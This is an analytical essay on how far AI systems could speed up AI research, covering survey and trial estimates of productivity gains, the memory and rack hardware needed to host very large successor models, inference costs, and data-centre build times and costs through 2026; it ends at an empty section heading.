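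Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But in all 129 moments the person is known to have chosen badly, so a model could win often without being a better researcher. Anthropic therefore also tested 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

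Suppose one decision in ten in a normal session is a detour and the other nine are strong moves. A model that chooses better than the person on 64 percent of the detours and 20 percent of the strong moves would do so on about 24 percent of all decisions. Letting it make every decision would therefore make the research worse, though it could still be useful as a second opinion when a session seems stuck. The rise from 51 to 64 percent within five months, measured on the same set of moments, is real progress, and Anthropic calls it an early signal.

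Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing what a company should investigate. OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind its recent models came from. Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers, who work on the main training run, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that the main idea was human but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

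According to OpenAI's September figures, planning had remained a very small share of what its agents wrote. That month, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged its newest model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

In response to the objection that choosing what to work on matters most, Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at that, so a few people with good judgement could steer a very large amount of work.

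AI researchers could plausibly make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, since they can write the code for experiments with almost no human time, but they still need chips to run them. If one idea in ten works out for a human team and one in twenty for an AI team, the AI team needs twice as many experiments for each success. Judgement therefore matters more when chips are scarce relative to researchers, as they are in a company that runs thousands of AI researchers on a fixed stock of hardware.

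### From faster tasks to faster research

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about their output. The median respondent estimated producing around 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to think it was a lot lower.

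People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a controlled trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, though developers may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

Trials like that one now probably underestimate how much AI helps developers. METR (2026) reported in February that fewer developers were willing to do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and that 30 to 50 percent of participants were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR now treats its own estimate as a probable lower bound. The true effect is probably somewhere in the wide range between the low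 estimates from controlled trials and the high estimates from surveys.

The meaning of "4 times as much" is also unclear. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about the value of what they produced separately from speed, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours with an agent on a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours to build by hand, a tenfold gain in speed. If the researcher would otherwise have spent an hour reading the raw numbers and learned just as much, the dashboard added three hours of work.

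*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition of the speed-up from AI. It compares the company as it is now with a version in which employees have no AI but do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast. The speed-up is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two. The essay's best guess for Anthropic at the time of Mythos Preview was about 1.55, with low confidence.

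OpenAI got a similar answer when it asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute. A team that would be equally happy with 60 people and agents or 100 people and no agents values the agents as multiplying its headcount by about 1.7. These are still opinions, but people probably answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked for a multiple.

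AI progress depends on compute for experiments and larger training runs as well as on researchers' labour, so even a true fourfold speed-up of the researchers would make progress less than four times as fast. Redwood Research roughly estimates that it would make progress about 1.75 times as fast, or 1.3 to 2.1 times under other weightings it considers somewhat plausible. By the same conversion, a 1.55-fold speed-up of the researchers would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

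By November 2026 the estimates had risen. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research and development about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. At 1.9 times, a year of research takes a little over six months. The estimate covers a newer internal model, so it doesn't contradict the lower guesses for Mythos Preview. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the overall pace and concluded that its latest model had not reached that threshold. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could be confident of that when the estimate is so close to two.

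The models have shown little sign yet of a matching jump. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's own version shows 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions use different sets of tests, as TechRadar notes, so the 17 percent difference may not be meaningful. A jump could still come, because the heaviest use of agents began only in mid-2026 and a model takes months to train.

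### What AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which agents would first speed up programmers, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles by themselves. Anthropic's index suggests that the company spent 2026 moving through the middle of this progression.

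Opinions split on what would happen after that, and academics doubted explosive growth more than people at the companies did. Both groups had reasons for bias. Company staff have seen the strongest systems but also have a stake in them. The sample is skewed too. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, often because they had published on self-improvement or been recommended by another participant. Of the 25 who took part, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

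Of the twenty participants who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. So far, Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos Preview, but in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

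Participants most often expected secrecy because of competition, but ten pointed to limited compute. Chips used to answer customers' questions aren't available for research, and one researcher guessed that spending $100,000 on compute for an AI that does research might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries.

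## What it takes to run a successor

The guess that $100,000 of compute might replace $1,000,000 of salaries depends on the cost of running a model good enough to do the research. A finished model is a very large file. To use it, a company has to keep all its parameters in the memory of working chips, which engineers call hosting. If system 2 is much larger than system 1, the company has to run it slowly on the old machines or wait for new ones.

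### Why a large model needs a special machine

An AI chip reads the numbers it works on from high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor. This memory is fast but scarce. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of it. A model with 10 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10 terabytes, or 10,000 gigabytes, so its parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 Rubin chips.

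The full requirement has two parts:

*memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token*

Developers can reduce the memory needed for a model's parameters by storing each one less precisely. Using half a byte per parameter instead of one byte halves that memory, but it can make the model slightly worse because each parameter can take only 16 values instead of 256.

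The second part is working memory. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model saves some intermediate results for every token in a conversation. Otherwise, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every token it wrote. An AI researcher's conversation includes all the code, error messages and results it has looked at, so it can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

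The analyst Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size and cost of models from hardware specifications, thinks that a model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 230 kilobytes of working memory per token. A conversation of 500,000 tokens would then need 115 gigabytes. On a machine with 20 terabytes of memory, the parameters take up 10 terabytes at one byte each, which leaves room for about 87 such conversations. The conversations share one copy of the parameters, so adding another AI researcher takes only another 115 gigabytes until the machine is full.

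The chips that share a model also have to exchange data quickly. Most large models are mixtures of experts, whose parameters are divided into many groups, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Using only these active parameters for each token greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the machine still has to keep every expert in memory because the next token may need different ones. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between chips.

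DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how slow links between servers can make a large model harder to run. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Each expert layer uses 8 of its 256 experts per token, and DeepSeek spread the experts over many eight-chip servers. Links between servers are much slower than links inside one, so the company limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

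Nvidia lists 14.4 terabytes per second for the links inside its recent eight-chip servers, but only 0.8 to 1.6 terabytes per second for their connection to the outside network. A rack-scale system avoids most of this slowdown by putting 72 chips on the fast links. According to Koparkar's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, an Nvidia article, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking performs ten times better on a 72-chip rack than on eight-chip servers with H200 chips. Nvidia sells the rack and chose this comparison, and the rack's chips are also a generation newer, so the links probably account for only part of the gain.

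### The machines of 2026

An eight-chip H100 server, the standard machine of 2023, has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, according to Nvidia's *Appendix C*. Nvidia's eight-chip Rubin server, from three years later, has 2.3 terabytes. The move to racks made a much bigger difference.

| Nvidia machine | Chips | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 TB |
| B200 server | 8 | 1.4 TB |
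| B300 server | 8 | 2.1 TB |
| Rubin server | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 TB |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 TB |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB |
| Kyber rack (planned) | 144 | about 147 TB |

Nesov's rule of thumb is that the parameters should fill no more than about half of the memory, leaving the rest for conversations. At half a byte per parameter, a machine can then hold one trillion parameters per terabyte of memory. A GB300 rack can hold 20 trillion, and an H100 server can hold 0.64 trillion.

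A model with 140 trillion parameters takes 70 terabytes of memory at half a byte per parameter. That is just under half of a Kyber rack's memory, but more than three times a Vera Rubin rack's. No rack that Nvidia sold in 2026 could hold it.

Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, has only slightly more memory than its predecessor, the GB300 rack, so it can't fit much larger models. It can read that memory about 2.4 times as fast, at 1,400 terabytes per second instead of 576, and its chips exchange data at 216 terabytes per second instead of 130. Replacing GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks therefore lets a company run the same models faster.

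Amazon and Google design their own chips. Amazon's Trainium 2 rack-scale system has 64 chips and about 6 terabytes of memory, less than half as much as the GB200 rack. Nesov suspects that Anthropic chose a size of around 3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4 to suit the Trainium 2 system.

Google connects its chips, called TPUs, in much larger groups called pods. In most of these pods, each chip links directly only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. A mixture of experts, in which any chip may need to reach any other, therefore runs less efficiently on these pods than their memory alone would suggest. Google's TPU 8i pod shortens these paths and has about 295 terabytes of memory, by Nesov's count, which is enough for the 140-trillion-parameter model with plenty of room for conversations. He expects Google to finish installing these pods in large numbers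 in 2027.

### Splitting a model across several machines

A model too big for one rack can run on several. Each rack holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. The layers have to run in order, so using more racks makes each token take longer to produce.

Nesov works out the limit from the speed of the memory. Suppose that each of *N* racks uses half its memory for parameters and half for conversations, and that one rack takes a time *T* to read its whole memory. In one pass through the model, a conversation has to wait for every rack to read its parameters, which takes *N* × *T*/2. It also has to wait while the racks read working memory. The line handles *N* groups of conversations at once, and each rack reads only one group's working memory at a time, so this adds just *T*/2 in total:

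*time per pass = (N + 1) × T / 2*

Nvidia's specifications imply that *T* is 23 milliseconds for the GB200 rack, 35 for the GB300 and 15 for Vera Rubin. Models can guess a few tokens ahead and check the guesses together, and Nesov assumes this produces three tokens per pass. At that rate, a single GB300 rack could write at most 86 tokens per second in each conversation.

The 140-trillion-parameter model needs seven Vera Rubin racks. A pass takes about 59 milliseconds, which allows about 51 tokens per second. On H100 servers, the model would need a line of 219 machines, and each conversation would get little more than one token per second. One Kyber rack could reach about 94 tokens per second at the memory speed Nvidia announced in 2025. These speeds are all upper limits because they leave out the time data spends travelling between machines. But one planned Kyber rack would be less than twice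 as fast as seven existing Vera Rubin racks, so "does not fit" means that the model would be slower and more awkward to run.

Low speed also delays the next generation. In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes at 51 tokens per second, so about 4,000 rounds of attempts fit into 90 days. At 1.4 tokens per second, an attempt takes about 20 hours, and only about 110 rounds fit. Running more attempts in parallel gives more practice per round, but each round still has to finish before the model can learn from it.

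Nesov thinks hardware has already held back a generation in this way. He estimates that the largest training runs for 2024's models used enough compute for about 4 trillion parameters, but the eight-chip servers of the time could run little more than 1 trillion at a good speed. He also suspects that OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 before enough suitable racks existed to serve it cheaply. His account is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because developers don't publish the sizes of these models.

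New machines also take time to bring into service after they arrive. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation. In a loop that produces a new model every few months, a one-month delay is noticeable, but it occurs only when a company changes machines.

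### The racks planned for 2027 to 2029

Nvidia announced the Kyber rack in March 2025 for the second half of 2027. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that each rack would draw 600 kilowatts and have 2.5 million parts. The rack is meant for a chip called Rubin Ultra, which has four processors in one package and 1,024 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia showed a tray of these chips a year after the announcement, and Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reported that each rack would hold 144 of them. That gives each rack 147 terabytes of memory.

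Some published figures are much higher. The storage engineer Glenn Lockwood noticed that Nvidia's slides listed the rack's memory as either 365 or 150 terabytes. The larger figure probably includes slower memory attached to the ordinary processors. Nvidia counts memory the same way for the GB300 rack, listing 37 terabytes of "fast memory", of which only 20 belong to the AI chips.

Nvidia first called the system NVL576 because it counted all four processors in each of the 144 packages, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. It now uses that name for a larger machine that joins eight racks with optical links. If each rack has 72 Rubin Ultra chips, the whole machine has about 590 terabytes of memory.

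In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed to 2028 because the circuit board that connects its trays was hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* adds that the eight-rack machine would probably also be late or scarce, and that Nvidia had cancelled a fallback design that bolted two racks together because customers disliked it. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covers the same claim, so these stories count as one piece of evidence.

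Nvidia denied the rumored Kyber delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin and Nvidia called its roadmap intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, pointed out that Nvidia had not addressed the Kyber reports. In November the company again described its roadmap as on track, without settling whether Kyber was delayed.

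Even if the report is right, running the 140-trillion-parameter model may not require Kyber. If Nvidia puts Rubin Ultra chips into its existing rack design, each rack of 72 would have about 74 terabytes of memory, and two racks in a line could hold the model. A delay would matter more for models several times larger, and Google would gain an advantage over companies that rely on Nvidia because its pods are bigger.

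Nvidia plans to follow Rubin Ultra with Feynman in 2028. Jon Peddie Research reports that a Feynman system will connect 1,152 chips, eight times as many as a Kyber rack. Nesov expects companies to install such systems in large numbers in 2029 and 2030, each with between 590 and 1,100 terabytes of memory.

### How large successors might be

Nesov has estimated how large frontier models will be if developers keep scaling them up in the current way. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for every active parameter and every training token. Published experiments suggest how many training tokens each active parameter should have, so the compute for a training run determines the best number of active parameters:

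*active parameters = √(training compute / (6 × tokens per active parameter))*

For a 2026 model he assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations and 120 tokens per active parameter. The formula gives 1.3 trillion active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active for each token, the model has about 10 trillion in total.

The same method needs more assumptions for 2028. Nesov expects about 15 times as much training compute. He also expects larger racks to let developers activate one parameter in 30 instead of one in eight. This uses compute more efficiently but requires 240 training tokens per active parameter. Under these assumptions, the formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion training tokens.

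He assumes that only about 200 trillion different tokens are available, so the data falls short by a factor of 4.5. To make up for this, he has the developer repeat the data 2.1 times and make the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be. That brings the model to 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total. For 2031 he gets 1,400 trillion.

| Model year | Training compute | Active parameters | Total parameters | Cost per million tokens read | Cost per million tokens written |
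|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | $0.79 | $12.50 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | $2.50 | $46 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | $12.30 | $67 |

These totals are sensitive to the assumptions. If developers in 2028 still activate one parameter in eight, the same calculation gives about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion, and four Vera Rubin racks could run the model. If good training data is plentiful, the total is about 110 trillion. A new training method could make the calculation irrelevant.

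The figure for 2026 has some outside support. Elon Musk has said that xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, and Nvidia uses a 10-trillion-parameter model as its example when advertising Vera Rubin's training speed. Neither shows how large any model from Anthropic or OpenAI is. The figure for 2031 depends on five more years of growth in compute and on machines that nobody has built, so it only roughly indicates where present trends lead.

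### Why a bigger model need not cost much more per token

The 2028 model in Nesov's table is 24 times as large as the 2026 one, but it costs only three to four times as much per token. He argues that a model's total size barely affects the cost of running it if the machine is large enough.

Reading a prompt is the simpler case. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active parameter and none for the inactive ones. Nesov's 10-trillion-parameter model needs 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to read a million tokens. A GB300 chip running at 60 percent of its top speed does that in about a quarter of an hour, which costs 79 cents at the rent he assumes.

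The speed at which chips read their memory usually limits how fast a model can generate text. In each pass, the chips read all the parameters once for all the conversations together, plus each conversation's own working memory. When more conversations share the machine, each accounts for a smaller share of the parameter reading.

If each conversation needs 115 gigabytes, a 20-terabyte rack has room for 130 conversations when the model's parameters fill 5 terabytes and 87 when they fill 10. The rack reads 20 terabytes per pass in both cases, so doubling the size of the model makes each token 50 percent more expensive. A 147-terabyte rack has room for about 1,235 conversations with the smaller model and 1,191 with the larger one, so doubling the size raises the cost per token by only about 4 percent.

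This holds only if the number of active parameters and the working memory stay the same. In practice developers increase those too, so the costs in the table still rise. A company also needs enough conversations to fill a large machine, but one running thousands of AI researchers would have plenty.

### The price of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic charged selected customers $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, five times the $5 and $25 it charged for Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's own cost per token rose by the same factor, the same chips could run only a fifth as many tokens of Mythos Preview as of Opus 4.6.

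The price may be a poor guide to the cost, though. Anthropic offered the model to a limited group of organisations to secure their software, so it may have set a high price mainly to discourage waste while chips were scarce. Nesov thought the price was probably a real one but would look too high by late 2026 as better machines came into use. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a model of the same class, at $10 and $50.

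Opus had a similar price cut in 2025, from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Nesov attributes the cut to there being enough Trainium 2 racks by then to run a model of that size properly. Others think Opus 4.5 was a smaller model, since it also generated text faster. In either case, the launch price of a large new model would be a poor guide to its price a year later.

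Nesov estimates that Anthropic's list price for Mythos 5 was about 13 times its cost for reading input and four times its cost for writing output. These figures assume that Mythos 5 is the 10-trillion-parameter model in his table, which Anthropic has not confirmed. A company that uses its own model for research pays the cost of running it and gives up whatever customers would have paid to use the same chips.

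Chan and colleagues report that researchers at Epoch AI found the price of matching a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounted for some of the fall, but a substantial part came from better software. If a successor costs ten times as much per token as its predecessor, a ninefold yearly fall would cancel the increase in about a year, and a 900-fold yearly fall would cancel it in about four months.

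More recently, token prices were still falling even though chips were getting more expensive to rent. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (November 2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said token prices had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. At that rate, they would fall about sixfold in a year. Meanwhile, some customers were paying up to twice their original rate to keep renting older chips. Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each chip produces many more tokens than before, or if sellers accept thinner profits. Only an increase in tokens per chip would let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it has.

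### How many copies can work on the next generation

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers OpenAI could run. The company has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, the compute would support about 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

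The calculation assumes that a system as good as a human expert needs no more computing power to run than present models do. If the successor needs ten times as much computing power per token, the same chips produce only a tenth as many tokens. If it also thinks ten times as long about each problem, each day of research uses ten times as many tokens. With both changes, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many AI researchers.

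| Assumption | Tokens per day | Tokens per researcher-day | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present running costs | 10¹³ | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Ten times the cost per token | 10¹² | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Ten times the tokens as well | 10¹² | 5 million | 200,000 |
| Only a tenth of the chips for research | 10¹¹ | 5 million | 20,000 |

The table includes the last row because the first three give research all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. Even 20,000 expert researchers would be several times the current staff of any AI company.

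Nesov's figures suggest that the increase in cost is realistic. A 72-chip GB300 rack running his 10-trillion-parameter model on long conversations would generate about 450 million tokens a day. Generating 10¹³ tokens a day would take about 22,000 of these racks, or about 9,000 Vera Rubin racks if output grows with memory speed. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, Nvidia was making more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month in late 2026. One company would need up to nine months of Nvidia's entire Vera Rubin production to run a model of that size at the rate in the first row. Shorter conversations would require far fewer racks because they need less working memory.

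The assumption about tokens is harder to check. At the price of Mythos Preview, 500,000 written tokens cost $62.50. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI each day, about 38 times as much, and it did not replace the researcher. Much of that money probably paid for models to reread long conversations, and some for agents whose work produced nothing useful. Still, the gap suggests that half a million tokens is too few for a full day of useful research, at least with the models of 2026.

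The number of equivalent researchers also combines how many AI researchers there are with how fast they work. A model that writes 60 tokens per second produces 500,000 tokens in about two and a third hours. If that is a day's work for a human researcher, each AI researcher does about ten human days of work every day, and the 20 million equivalent researchers would be about 2 million AI researchers working at ten times human speed. Having fewer, faster researchers is better for the loop, because some research steps have to happen in order and adding researchers doesn't speed them up. If a successor is so large that it writes at a third of the speed, each AI researcher takes three times as long to reach an answer, however many others work alongside it.

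Lower running costs could make up for the lost copies, but costs would have to fall as fast as new generations raise them. If a new generation arrived every six months and cost ten times as much per token to run as the last, the cost of a fixed ability would have to fall 100-fold a year to keep the same number of AI researchers running on the same chips. That is within the range of 9- to 900-fold a year that Epoch AI found, but part of that fall came from newer hardware, which a company with a fixed stock of chips would not get.

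## The cost and time of building ever larger systems

So far, the leading AI companies have been able to keep adding chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each successor needs more compute than the last, the pace at which AI systems can produce their successors depends on how long such growth can continue, what it costs and how long each new machine takes to build.

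### How fast the hardware is growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of fourfold to sixfold. It estimates that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Longer training runs explain much of the difference. Training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, and 3.3 times 1.4 is 4.6, close to five. Runs should stop getting longer around 2027, when the largest reach their ideal length. Companies can also rent a larger share of the world's chips, or use a larger share of their own chips for training, but neither share can pass 100 percent.

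Growth in the supply of chips has also slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

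Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which matter most for hosting a large successor.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong before. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the next few years of AI, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65. The stock roughly tripled that year.

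### The price of a run and the price of a gigawatt

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that the most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. This figure is very uncertain, and it covers only electricity and the part of the chips' working life that the run used up.

Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment maker Cisco, gave a much higher figure, saying that training a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion. According to Wallstreetcn's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*, he added that the developer must earn $20 billion to $30 billion to make that back, although a newer model may replace the model within months. Patel's figure is a remark rather than a measurement, but it may be higher because it includes more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI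 spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, generating training data and other research. At the same ratio, a $400 million training run would be part of about $4 billion in total spending on research compute.

In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. An AI system that did all the researchers' work would therefore save at most about half of that cost, and the compute needed to run it would offset some of the saving.

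The industry prices the machines by the gigawatt, which is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of the site's total power, including cooling, the total cost is closer to $30 billion.

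Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ partly because they are based on different chips. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, while Nvidia gave $50 billion to $60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports Bernstein's view that Nvidia was looking ahead to future chips. The server maker Foxconn later estimated $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, plus about $1.3 billion a year for electricity, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Since a year of electricity costs less than 3% as much as the systems, companies that can get enough power can easily afford it.

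Owning and running a gigawatt of servers costs about $8.5 billion a year in a model by Epoch AI, which spreads the price of the hardware over its working life. A 90-day training run that used a whole gigawatt site would cost about $2.1 billion. That is several times the cost of any known run, so probably either developers have not yet used a site of that size for a single run, or outsiders have not yet estimated the cost of the runs that did. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. If AI progress made chips obsolete sooner, each training run would cost more.

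### How long a site takes to build

The largest AI data centre by power in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis second, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, third, at 824. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips, which is more than New Carlisle has.

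By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The computing record is growing about 3.3-fold a year and the electrical record about 2.3-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.4 a year, comes from chips that do more work per watt.

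The Colossus 2 data center took between 13 and 16 months to reach one gigawatt of total power, compared with the 12 its owner had projected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks its construction using satellite images and company filings. The owner, now the AI division of SpaceX, began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first 239 megawatts were running by October. Capacity had doubled by April 2026 and nearly doubled again by June, at a total cost of $35.8 billion. To get power quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

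Other large American sites take up to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or permits show that work has begun, so these times exclude site searches and power negotiations. But sites open in phases, and Colossus 2 had chips running less than eight months after land clearing started.

Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in early 2027, about where the seven-month trend would put the record. It projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million in January 2028, when the trend would put the record at about 5 million. This shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the projections include only sites already under construction, and a company that builds as fast as SpaceX could still start a larger site and have it running by then.

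A three-month training run is much shorter than any of these construction times, so several generations may train on the same site. A company that starts building a site today is building it for a successor designed by an AI that does not exist yet.

### How far apart the generations would be

A simple formula combines the growth of hardware with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that each successor needs *k* times as much effective compute as the last, that a company's hardware grows *g*-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows *a*-fold a year. After *t* years, effective compute has grown by a factor of (*g* × *a*)^*t*. Setting this equal to *k* gives the time between generations:

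*years between generations = ln k / (ln g + ln a)*

The table uses a tenfold step in effective compute. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a common estimate for recent years.

| Hardware growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency growth per year | Years between generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | none | 1.9 |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 |
| none | 3-fold | 2.1 |

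At these rates, hardware and algorithms contribute about equally, so if either stopped growing, the time between generations would roughly double. That time also depends heavily on *k*, which nobody knows. If both keep growing, a threefold step takes about six months and a twofold step takes less than four.

The cost rises quickly even when better algorithms account for half of the improvement. With one-year generations, each successor needs 3.3 times as much hardware as the last, and a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so each machine costs about 2.5 times as much as the one before. If the first machine costs as much as Colossus 2, the next three cost about $91 billion, $231 billion and $587 billion.

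The formula leaves out the dependence between *g* and *a*. Researchers use hardware to test ideas, so algorithmic efficiency might grow more slowly if hardware stopped growing. It might also grow faster as AI systems take over more of the research. The figures in the last row of the table could therefore be too high or too low.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to design, train and test each model. A gap of less than four months leaves little time for a three-month training run, so for small steps the length of the run determines the gap instead. Hardware also arrives in large blocks. Colossus 2 quadrupled its computing power between October 2025 and June 2026, and its next expansion was not due until early 2027.

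A company can also do one larger training run without buying more hardware, by giving up its experiments. If a tenth of its research compute goes to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, that run could be up to ten times larger. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by shifting more of their chips to training. But a company can only do this once, and without experiments, AI that designs its successors would have trouble finding the next improvement.

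### Why the growth may slow

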